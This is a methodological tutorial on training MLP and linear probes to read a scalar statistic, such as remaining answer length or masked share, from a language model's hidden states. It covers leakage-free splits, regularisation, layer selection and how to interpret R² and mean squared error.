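# Testing whether a hidden state encodes a scalar statistic with an MLP probe

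## What the test is and what it is meant to show

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. The network's own weights stay fixed during this training. Some probes are small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), trained to predict a single number, such as how many tokens of an answer are still to come. If such a probe predicts well on data it was not trained on, researchers often conclude that the model "encodes" the number. "Encodes" can mean at least three different things, and a good score supports one of them much better than the other two.

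### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately.

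Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a communication channel, the residual stream. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth the stream is therefore a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

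A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Because attention moves information across positions, the hidden state of one token can carry facts about the whole sequence, such as how many tokens came before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden-state space, and the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to hold a number such as "tokens remaining". If the number is there at all, it is probably spread over many entries, and finding it takes a predictor that uses all of them together.

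### Linear probes and MLP probes

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and some independently defined features, subject to constraints on the form of the mapping. Those constraints are what separate one probe from another. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

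ŷ = w · h + b

All hidden states on the same flat slice at right angles to w get the same prediction, so the probe can only read along one direction. An MLP probe puts a hidden layer in between:

ŷ = v · ReLU(W h + c) + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which makes the probe nonlinear. Without it, the two sets of weights would be equivalent to a single set, and the probe would be linear. Given enough hidden units, the nonlinear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the hidden state.

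The idea predates modern language models. Ivanova and colleagues trace it to neuroscience, where David Cox and Robert Savoy (2003) and Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong (2005) predicted what people were looking at from patterns of brain activity. Several groups applied it to artificial networks in 2016. Among them, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure a system at many points without disturbing it. Their probes predicted categories, but the same method can predict a number, which makes the probe a regression.

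The probes discussed here all predict a feature from activations. Neuroscientists use "encoding" for the reverse, predicting activations from a feature, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) applies that usage to language models under the name "encoding probe". In that vocabulary, the probes discussed here are decoders, even when they are used to conclude that a model encodes something.

### What the number can be

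A scalar statistic is a single number that a rule assigns to each example or token position without using the hidden state. Published work has tested for four kinds of scalar statistic, which differ in where the true value comes from.

Some of these statistics are properties of the input. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from a row of mask tokens and fill them in over a series of denoising steps. The probe's target is the share of positions already filled in, which anyone with the sequence could calculate exactly by counting.

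Other targets depend on tokens the model has not yet generated. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the remaining length of an answer. If the full answer has T tokens, the target after token t is T − t. This value is not yet determined at token t, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and the same prompt can lead to answers of different lengths. The hidden state can therefore encode at most a forecast of it.

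A third kind summarises data in the prompt. In Garg (2026), *How High Is 0.6?*, small transformers receive the results of several studies and estimate the overall effect. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the model is not given. If τ² were known, each study should be weighted by wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the sums S₁ = Σwᵢ and S₂ = Σwᵢxᵢ would be sufficient statistics, meaning that they contain all the information in the data about the overall effect. Garg's main target is log S₁. The model can't compute it by counting, because it first has to infer τ² from how much the estimates vary.

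The last kind is a fact about training, such as how often or how recently the model saw an item. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets in sequence, each about different people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Afterwards, the average activations for the six groups lined up in the order of training, and linear probes could tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on people the probes had not seen. Training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of the usual five moved its average further towards the "recent" end, so position along this line reflects the amount of training as well as the order. The prompt contains none of this information, so it has to come from the weights.

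A training statistic is a number that describes how the model was trained on an item, while an inference statistic, such as the masked share or the remaining length, describes the current run.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

In the weakest sense, a model encodes a number if the number is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can predict it from the hidden state on held-out data. Alain and Bengio had this sense in mind when they described inserting probes to ask whether a given part of the model contains any information about a factor.

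A stronger claim is that the hidden state holds the number in a form the later layers can easily read. In a network where each layer sees only the output of the one before, no layer can hold more information about the input than its predecessor did (the data processing inequality). Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the linear probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the top. The layers had made information already present in the pixels easier to read. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but no one could read it quickly enough to escape the lion. Neuroscientists know the same problem as "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises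 objects.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the number, meaning that its output would change if the number in the hidden state were different. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Ivanova and colleagues cite a clear example from Abhilasha Ravichander's group, whose probes decoded a property that had been injected at random into half the inputs of a synthetic dataset. Determining whether the model uses the number requires a causal test, such as steering, in which the researcher changes the activations during a run and observes the output.

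A probe score is direct evidence only for the first of these claims, decodability. Rulli and colleagues conclude from their probe scores, before they report any intervention, that diffusion models "do internally encode" a signal related to the denoising step. That conclusion is fair if it means only that the signal can be decoded. Their later steering experiments provide evidence on whether the models use it.

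Linear probes offer some indirect evidence about the form in which a hidden state encodes a number. Every transformer layer begins by taking a linear projection of the residual stream, so a later layer could pick up in a single step any number that a linear probe can find. But a number can be linearly decodable and still be a minor feature of the hidden state. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They then regressed the activations on the two numbers, which explained about 20% of the variation in the random network, compared with 99% in a network trained to output the numbers with a penalty on large weights. The linear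 probe's accuracy did not reveal this difference.

### Why choose an MLP

Linear probes are easier to interpret. The usual reason to use an MLP probe instead is that the hidden state may encode a number along a curve, where no single direction tracks it.

Days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in order around a circle. Suppose the spacing is perfectly even, and number the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. With θ as the angle, starting from zero at Monday, the best linear readout of the day number works out at roughly

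ŷ = 4 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ

This gives 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday. The two days are neighbours on the circle but six apart in number, and a linear function has no way to jump between them. It also ranks Tuesday, at about 1.8, below Monday. Its R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for, is 0.66, although the hidden state fixes the day exactly. An MLP probe can cut the circle between Sunday and Monday and get all seven right. (So could two linear probes, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, but only if the researcher already suspects a circle.)

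Points on such a curve between the known values may not correspond to anything the model represents. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B and two older models and found seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as a time of day did. A regression probe would output 2.5 for a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the model probably has no such value.

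Linear probes can score below 0.66. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small recurrent networks that mark a token's position in a sequence by the length of a vector rather than its direction. In an idealised version where the direction is random, every state has a counterpart of the same length pointing the opposite way, so the best linear probe scores exactly zero. An MLP can still learn to measure the length.

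A linear probe can sometimes still recover a number that is stored along a curve. If a number s is stored as the point (s, s²) on a parabola, the first coordinate gives s with no error. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe reaches an R² of 0.985, even though the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. The paper explains the curve as a trade-off between using a separate dimension for every count, which would be wasteful, and using a single line, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

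In practice, the MLP's extra flexibility often helps little. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probes language models for signs of misconceptions, found that on a dataset of 565 examples an MLP never beat a linear probe by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and usually did slightly worse. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the two probes were nearly tied at predicting how difficult people find a question, but that the MLP was clearly better in one setting. When separating the successes of a reasoning model at high effort from its failures, the MLP scored 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

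An MLP probe can be much more accurate than a linear probe even when the model stores the underlying information linearly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on move lists from the board game Othello and probed it for the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes never got below 20% error, while a two-layer MLP reached 1.7%, and the paper concluded that the model's board representation was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and linear probes became highly accurate by the fourth layer. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. The MLP probe had been combining these two facts to compute the colour, which a linear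 probe cannot do with a weighted sum.

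## Collecting the activations and fitting the probe

Fitting a probe is ordinary supervised learning, with the hidden states as inputs and the scalar statistic as the output. In outline:

```
for each sequence:
    run the frozen model
    for each chosen token and layer:
        save the hidden state, the target and the sequence ID

assign whole sequences to train, validation or test

for each layer and each weight-decay setting:
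    standardise with the training mean and standard deviation
    train the probe until validation error stops falling

keep the layer and setting with the lowest validation error
score that one probe, once, on the test sequences
```

Some targets can be computed as soon as the model reads the text, but others depend on what it goes on to generate. To label tokens with the remaining length, the researcher lets the model finish its answer and then counts back from the end. Estimating the chance of success on a question takes several runs, and too few runs add noise to the label that no probe can predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used 50 runs for its smaller models but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 runs.

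### Choosing tokens and layers

A single run produces a hidden state for every token at every layer. Running 500 answers of 300 tokens each through a 32-layer model would give 4.8 million hidden states, so researchers usually keep only some of them.

The hidden state has to come from a token late enough for the model to have seen the relevant information. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used linear probes to read the size of numbers in ordinary or scientific notation. They took the hidden state at each number's last token. Partway through "5.7 × 10²", the model has not seen the exponent. To predict the ratio of two numbers, they used the last token of the prompt. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also reads a single late token, just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.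 When the best position isn't obvious, researchers can search for it, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did over the last few tokens of the prompt template.

An alternative is to average the hidden states of many tokens. This suppresses what is specific to each token and keeps what they share, which often makes a property of the whole sequence easier to predict. But averaging can also compute a statistic that the model itself did not. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 at masked tokens and 0 elsewhere. No single hidden state then encodes how much of the sequence is masked, but the average of that entry is exactly the masked share.

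Joining neighbouring hidden states raises the same problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed world models, networks that predict how an environment will change, for the positions and velocities of simulated objects. For one image-based model, their MLP probe received three consecutive states. A probe that can read a position from each state can calculate velocity by subtraction, so a good velocity score would be evidence about the three states together, not any one of them.

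If the researcher keeps every token, a 2,000-token answer counts twenty times as much as a 100-token answer, and the probe mostly learns about long answers. Taking the same number of tokens from each answer avoids this. The sample should also cover the range of inputs the conclusion is meant to apply to. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, its R² was above 0.998. A probe trained only on decimals fell to 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation fell to 0.34 on decimals.

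Researchers usually train one probe per layer, which shows where in the model the number is decodable. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) instead joins the hidden states from the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B into one input of 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. This gave clearly better predictions than single layers did, but a high score can no longer be attributed to any one hidden state. The probe also gets information that the model's next layer doesn't receive directly, since that layer's only input is the current residual stream.

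*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found that the version of the HuggingFace software library it used applies an extra normalisation step to the final hidden state before returning it. The average vector length dropped from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. A jump in probe score at the last layer could therefore reflect this normalisation as well as the layer's own computation.

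### Keeping related examples together

Splitting the data by token is probably the most damaging mistake in this procedure. Tokens from the same sequence resemble each other, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the sequence.

Suppose a probe has to predict the total length of an answer from the hidden state of one of its tokens. There are four answers, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. The hidden states contain information about which answer a token belongs to, but nothing else about that answer's length. If the researcher assigns tokens to the training and test sets at random, all four answers appear in both. The probe can then learn one length per answer and reach an R² of 1 on the test tokens.

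Now suppose the researcher holds out one whole answer at a time. The probe has no way to place the new answer, so its best guess is the average of the other three:

| Held-out answer | True length | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 |
| B | 200 | 267 |
| C | 300 | 233 |
| D | 400 | 200 |

The R² is now −0.78, which is worse than always guessing the overall mean. The hidden states are the same in both cases. Sampling more tokens from the four answers wouldn't help, because the probe would still have only four lengths to learn from.

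The problem remains even when the target changes within the sequence. If token 57 is in the training set and token 58 is in the test set, their hidden states are often similar and their remaining lengths differ by one.

Sequences can also be related to each other, and then the split has to keep each related group together. If the researcher samples ten answers to each prompt, all ten answers to a given prompt belong on the same side of the split. When Yen fitted probes to claims from biographies of well-known people, he kept all the claims about each person together.

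Leakage can also lower a score. Yen trained linear probes to detect when a text contradicts what the model learned in training, using a dataset that contains every question twice, once with a contradiction and once without. A random split often put one version in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected by chance. When he kept both versions in the same set, it was 0.56.

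Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with regressions that predict brain recordings from a language model's activations. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) compared random splits with splits into unbroken blocks of text, using GPT2-XL. The choice of split nearly reversed the ranking of the layers. The two sets of layer scores had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Under random splits, GPT2-XL's activations predicted the recordings less well than artificial features that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and how close sentences were within it. So a leaky split can mislead a researcher about which layers hold the information, as well as about how much there is.

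When the data are one long recording, there may be no separate sequences to hold out. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for brain studies, can split the recording into unbroken blocks of time and trim the edges of each block so that neighbouring samples don't end up on opposite sides of a boundary.

### Training the probe

The entries of a hidden state can differ widely in scale, and an entry with a large scale can dominate the early stages of training whether or not it is useful. Researchers therefore often standardise the entries first by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training set alone, as in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, so that no information about the test set gets into the training.

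Training an MLP probe with one hidden layer, ŷ = v · ReLU(W h + c) + b, means adjusting W, c, v and b to minimise the average squared error on the N training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖v‖²)

Here yᵢ is the true value for example i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a 4,096-dimensional hidden state and 256 hidden units, the parameter count is:

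| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| W | 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 |
| c | 256 |
| v | 256 |
| b | 1 |
| Total | 1,049,089 |

The MLP probe has about 1.05 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same hidden state has 4,097. If the training set consists of 500 answers with 300 tokens each, the MLP has about seven parameters for each of the 150,000 examples. But the tokens of one answer are far from independent, and the MLP has about 2,100 parameters per answer, so it could easily fit the peculiarities of all 500.

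Two standard remedies are weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay is the penalty term in the loss, which makes the probe prefer small weights unless the data give it a good reason for large ones. With early stopping, the researcher tracks the error on the validation set during training and stops once it no longer improves. (The validation examples have to be whole sequences here too. A software routine that sets aside a random tenth of the tokens brings the leak back in.)

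Even linear probes can need regularization. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, fitted linear probes to a world model's 768-dimensional state, and some of them had strongly negative R² values without a penalty. She then chose the penalty strength on held-out data, and did the same for an MLP probe with 64 hidden units.

Published MLP probes vary a good deal in size:

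| Source | Hidden units | Restraints on overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Vakalis | 64 | weight decay chosen on held-out data |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | 128, then 64 | fixed weight decay, early stopping |
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures* | 256 | weight decay chosen on validation data, early stopping |
| Piskorz and colleagues | 512 | fixed weight decay, early stopping |

A probe's width is hard to judge without knowing the amount of independent data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had 1,000 simulated episodes of 100 steps each and split them by episode, which gave their small probe 800 independent training episodes. Rulli and colleagues, who probed diffusion models for the share of positions already filled in, used a much larger probe than those in the table. It has five blocks, most of them up to 1,024 units wide, and would have about 10.5 million parameters with a 4,096-dimensional input.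 They trained it on only 300 underlying examples, though each example supplied many hidden states and they varied the answer length and the number of denoising steps between passes.

A wide probe is acceptable in itself, since a held-out score penalises overfitting. Comparing several widths is still useful, partly because it helps show how much of the computation the probe is doing.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

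Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they pick the layer by its test score, that score will be too high on average, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance in that test set.

Suppose all 32 layers are equally good, and each measured R² has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of 32 such errors averages about 2.07 standard deviations above zero, so the layer with the highest measured R² would look about 0.06 better than it is. This bias is smaller in practice because the errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, but it grows if the search also covers token positions and penalty strengths.

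The remedy is to make every choice on validation data and use the test set once. Yuchi and colleagues picked the layer with the highest validation R² and plotted only that layer's test results. Rulli and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by showing the score at every layer.

With little data, a single test set may be too small to give a stable score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested cross-validation. It split the data 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and each time chose the layer and the penalty using only the training part. The average test score was 0.881, where 0.5 is chance. This average evaluates the whole procedure, including the search for a layer, and the chosen layer may well have differed between splits.

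Significance tests need a similar correction. Yen compared his probes with random directions at 21 layers. Layer 18 had a p-value of 0.046 on its own, but 0.93 after correction for the 21 comparisons. Only the last layer remained significant, and only with two of the three methods he tried for drawing the random directions.

Even good validation finds the best layer only for data like the validation data. On held-out examples of their original task, Yen's probes had an accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. He then used them to distinguish claims in which a model had corrected a false date from claims in which it had copied the date. On this new task, they scored 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

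### Fitting the output to the target

The MLP above can output any number, but many targets can take only certain values. For a share between 0 and 1, Rulli and colleagues passed the probe's output z through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps every prediction inside that range. However, the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. At z = 5 the prediction is 0.993 and the slope is below 0.007, so training is slow to correct a prediction that is wrongly close to 0 or 1.

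Angles need different treatment because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained one probe to predict the cosine and another to predict the sine, then calculated the angle from the two predictions.

When targets have a long tail, as answer lengths do, squared error gives the largest values too much weight. A 10% error is 5 tokens on a 50-token answer and 500 tokens on a 5,000-token answer. After squaring, the second error counts 10,000 times as much, so short answers have little effect on the fit. If the target is the logarithm of the length, both errors count about the same. Yuchi and colleagues used their probes to predict log₂ of each number. Lengths of zero need a small change, such as log(1 + y), and a plain logarithm doesn't work for negative targets.

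The transform also changes what the score means. A probe can have a high R² for log-length but a poor one for length if it gets the order of magnitude right but misses the longest answers by thousands of tokens. Converting the predictions back to lengths doesn't fully solve this, because squared error on a log scale pulls predictions towards the mean logarithm. Exponentiating that mean gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the lengths vary.

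Piskorz and colleagues found a case where taking logarithms did not help. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue and, before the model wrote anything, tried to predict the number it would produce. Their three targets were the number the model writes when it always picks the most likely token, and the mean and median of 100 sampled answers. These targets can be negative, and they range over several orders of magnitude across the full dataset.

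Their solution was to predict the size and the digits separately. They write the target as

y = r × 10ᵐ, with m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋

so that 347 becomes m = 2 and r = 3.47. One MLP takes the hidden states and gives a probability for each possible m. A second MLP takes the hidden states together with a candidate scale 10ᵐ and predicts r for that scale. The final prediction adds up r × 10ᵐ for the three most probable values of m, weighted by their probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues trained the first network, froze it, and then trained the second, which worked better than training both at once.

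They compared this magnitude-factorised probe with a plain MLP that had the same hidden width, 512 units, and the same learning rate. The comparison used the dataset with the narrowest range of values, from −1 to 1. The table gives the mean squared errors, with the reduction measured against the better of the two plain MLPs:

| Target | Plain MLP | Plain MLP, log scale | Factorised probe | Reduction |
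|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest-token answer | 0.0255 | 0.0400 | 0.0150 | 41% |
| Mean | 0.0092 | 0.0091 | 0.0061 | 33% |
| Median | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0058 | 42% |

The log scale made almost no difference for the mean and median, and raised the error for the likeliest-token answer by more than half.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. The factorised probe has two networks and roughly twice as many parameters as the plain one, and the shared learning rate may have suited it better. The number series were short windows cut from a much smaller set of curves, 120 windows per curve, and Piskorz and colleagues assigned the windows to training and test sets at random. Overlapping windows could therefore end up in both sets, which might benefit a larger probe more. Still, the hidden states were identical in every column of the table, so the differences in error must come from the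 probes and how they were trained.

### When a low score is the probe's fault

Piskorz and colleagues conclude that hidden states may contain something even if one kind of probe fails to find it. A researcher who had tried only the plain MLP on a log scale would have underestimated how much information Llama-2-7B's hidden states contain about its next number.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* probably contains a clearer false negative. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe's predictions of the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured rates. The MLP probe's correlation was only 0.11, lower than the 0.19 from question length alone. An MLP can copy any linear probe with two hidden units, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so this one could have represented anything the linear probe found. Most likely, training didn't find that solution, as there were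 only 640 training questions for 256 hidden units. The paper instead suggests that the signal may have become "genuinely less accessible".

The same paper reports an even larger gap on programming problems, with 458 training examples. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, the linear probe scored 0.91 at predicting which problems the model would solve, and the MLP scored 0.56, barely above chance. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they scored 0.90 and 0.89. A bad training run, or an unlucky choice of settings on the 114 validation examples, seems a much more plausible explanation for the smaller model's gap than information stored in a form that a linear probe can decode and an MLP can't.

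A linear probe trained on the same data is a quick check on an MLP probe. If the MLP does clearly worse, it has almost certainly been badly fitted, and the training error helps to find out why. If the training error is low but the validation error is high, the probe has overfitted and needs more sequences, fewer hidden units or a stronger penalty. If both are high, the learning rate, the scale of the inputs or the form of the target may be at fault, or training may have stopped too early. The hidden state may also not encode the statistic, but a single poorly performing probe can't establish that.

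## Reading R² and mean squared error against the variance of the target

A probe's error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the target varies. Predicting answer length to within about 30 tokens is good when answers range from 10 to 2,000 tokens, but when they all have between 80 and 120 tokens, guessing 100 every time would be more accurate. R² accounts for this by comparing the probe's error with the variance of the target.

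### Why the mean is the reference

For test examples with true values yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, the mean squared error (MSE) and R² are

MSE = average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(y)

The variance appears because it is the lowest error anyone can reach without any information about the individual example. Such a predictor is a constant baseline: it has to give the same value c every time. Its mean squared error is

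average of (yᵢ − c)² = Var(y) + (ȳ − c)²

where ȳ is the mean of the target. The last term vanishes when c = ȳ, so the mean is the best constant and Var(y) is its error. An R² of 1 means no error at all, and an R² of 0 means that the probe does no better than the mean.

R² is negative when the probe's mean squared error exceeds the target's variance. This can't happen to a properly fitted linear probe on its own training data, because with all its weights set to zero it would predict the mean and score 0. On new data, the score can fall below zero if the probe overfits, as happened with the probes that Vakalis fitted without a penalty, or if the target shifts between the training and test sets.

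Authors differ on which mean to use. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* uses the mean of the test data, which isn't available when the probe is trained. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) uses the mean of the training data. Predicting the mean of n independent training examples gives an expected squared error on new data of (1 + 1/n) × Var(y), slightly more than the variance.

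The difference is negligible for large n, but it matters for the four answers of 100 to 400 tokens in the previous section. There the probe guessed the average of the three training answers each time and got an R² of −0.78. With n = 3 and an estimated variance of 16,667, the expected squared error of the training mean is 4/3 × 16,667 = 22,222. The probe's MSE was also 22,222, so its R² by this definition is 0, which is a fairer score for a probe that only guessed the training mean. A mildly negative R² on a small dataset often means only that the probe had no useful information about the target.

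### What the scores mean for a share between 0 and 1

Take a target whose values are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, or 0.083. The square root of the MSE gives a typical error in the target's own units:

| R² | MSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The probe's root mean squared error is the target's standard deviation times √(1 − R²). At an R² of 0.5, the error is therefore only 29% smaller than the standard deviation, and reducing it to half the standard deviation requires an R² of 0.75.

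Rulli and colleagues note that in the deepest layers of a diffusion model, their MLP probe's MSE was close to half the variance of the share of positions already filled in. If positions are filled in at a steady rate, that share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the probe is typically off by about 0.20. Its estimate for a half-finished answer could easily be 30% or 70%.

R² also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a probe separates only shares above one half from shares below it, and predicts 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly. Its R² is 0.75, although it can't distinguish 0.05 from 0.45. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, recommends always plotting the errors alongside R². For this probe, a plot of predictions against true values would show two flat steps.

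### Equal errors, unequal scores

Suppose a probe with an R² of 0.9 on the uniform target is tested only on examples where the true share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If its errors are as large there as elsewhere, its MSE is still 0.0083. But the variance of the target within this band is only 0.2²/12 = 0.0033, so R² drops to −1.5, even though the probe and the hidden states are the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

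The choice of tokens alone can cause range restriction. Rulli and colleagues trained separate probes on masked tokens, on filled-in tokens and on both together. Masked tokens come mostly from early steps, when the share is low, and filled-in tokens mostly from late ones. If the answer fills in steadily and every token counts equally, the variance of the share is 1/12 over all tokens but only 1/18 within either type. An MSE of 0.042 would then give an R² of 0.5 on all tokens but 0.25 on masked tokens alone.

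Layers are easier to compare, because the target's variance is the same at every layer if the test tokens are the same. To compare results across datasets or token types, readers need the variance as well as R². When a paper gives both R² and MSE, readers can calculate the variance as MSE / (1 − R²).

Low variance can also make a worthless probe look perfect. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give a toy example with an input X and two targets. One target is always 0. The other equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe has zero error on the constant target, about which X contains no information, and a large error on the other, about which X contains 1.66 bits. (The paper describes X as continuous, but this figure is correct only if X takes ten equally likely values, none of them 0.)

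This weakness applies to raw error much more than to R², although they present it as a weakness of probing in general. The best prediction of the second target is X/2. If X is a whole number from 1 to 10, this prediction has an MSE of 9.6 against a target variance of 11.7, which gives a low but positive R² of 0.18. For the constant target, R² is 0/0, which is undefined and so can't be mistaken for a good score.

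Other ways of scaling the error don't have this advantage. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used probes to predict a language model's future hidden states and divided each MSE by the largest MSE in the experiment. The scaled errors were similar however far ahead the probes had to predict. This could mean that the probes were all good or all useless, and dividing by the variance of the target would have shown which.

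### Pooled and within-group scores

Suppose a researcher combines equal numbers of trivia answers, which average 60 tokens, and maths answers, which average 260. Within each dataset the lengths have a standard deviation of 50. The total variance has two parts:

Var(y) = variance between dataset means + average variance within datasets = 10,000 + 2,500

A probe that only identifies the dataset, and so predicts either 60 or 260, explains all the variance between datasets. Its R² is 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8, even though it makes the same prediction for long and short maths answers.

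To see what a probe achieves within the datasets, the researcher can compare its MSE with the within-dataset variance alone. If a share b of the total variance lies between datasets,

within-group R² = 1 − (1 − pooled R²) / (1 − b)

With b = 0.8, pooled R² values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to within-group R² values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A probe with a pooled R² of 0.7 would therefore do worse than predicting the average length for each dataset, even though 0.7 looks respectable.

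Recognising the dataset is often easy. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested five networks that process recordings of electrical brain activity. A linear probe on each network's activations identified which of two datasets a recording came from with perfect accuracy. Accuracy was still perfect with 88 recordings from each dataset, and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. The datasets differed in equipment, preprocessing and patients, so the probe had many differences to use. Text datasets usually differ in subject and format, and a probe could probably detect those differences just as easily in a language model's hidden states.

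Merzouk and colleagues avoid the problem in their study of remaining length by scoring each dataset separately, against the best constant for that dataset.

Cross-validation splits the data into several parts and tests on each in turn. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish between pooling the squared errors from all parts into one R² and averaging a separate R² for each part. Averaging is risky when the parts are small. If one part contains only two answers, of 200 and 210 tokens, their variance is 25, and an error of 20 tokens on each gives an R² of −15, which can ruin the average.

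### Correlation ignores bias

Some papers report the correlation r between predictions and true values, or its square. A constant bias in the predictions changes neither. A probe whose predictions on the uniform target are always exactly 0.5 too high has r = 1 and an R² of −2.

The exact relationship is

R² = r² − (r − k)² − b²

where k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the target, and b is the average error divided by the target's standard deviation. The two subtracted terms are penalties for the wrong spread and the wrong average, so R² can never exceed r². *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* warns that r measures correlation rather than accuracy, and notes that r and r² are still among the most common measures of predictive accuracy in many fields.

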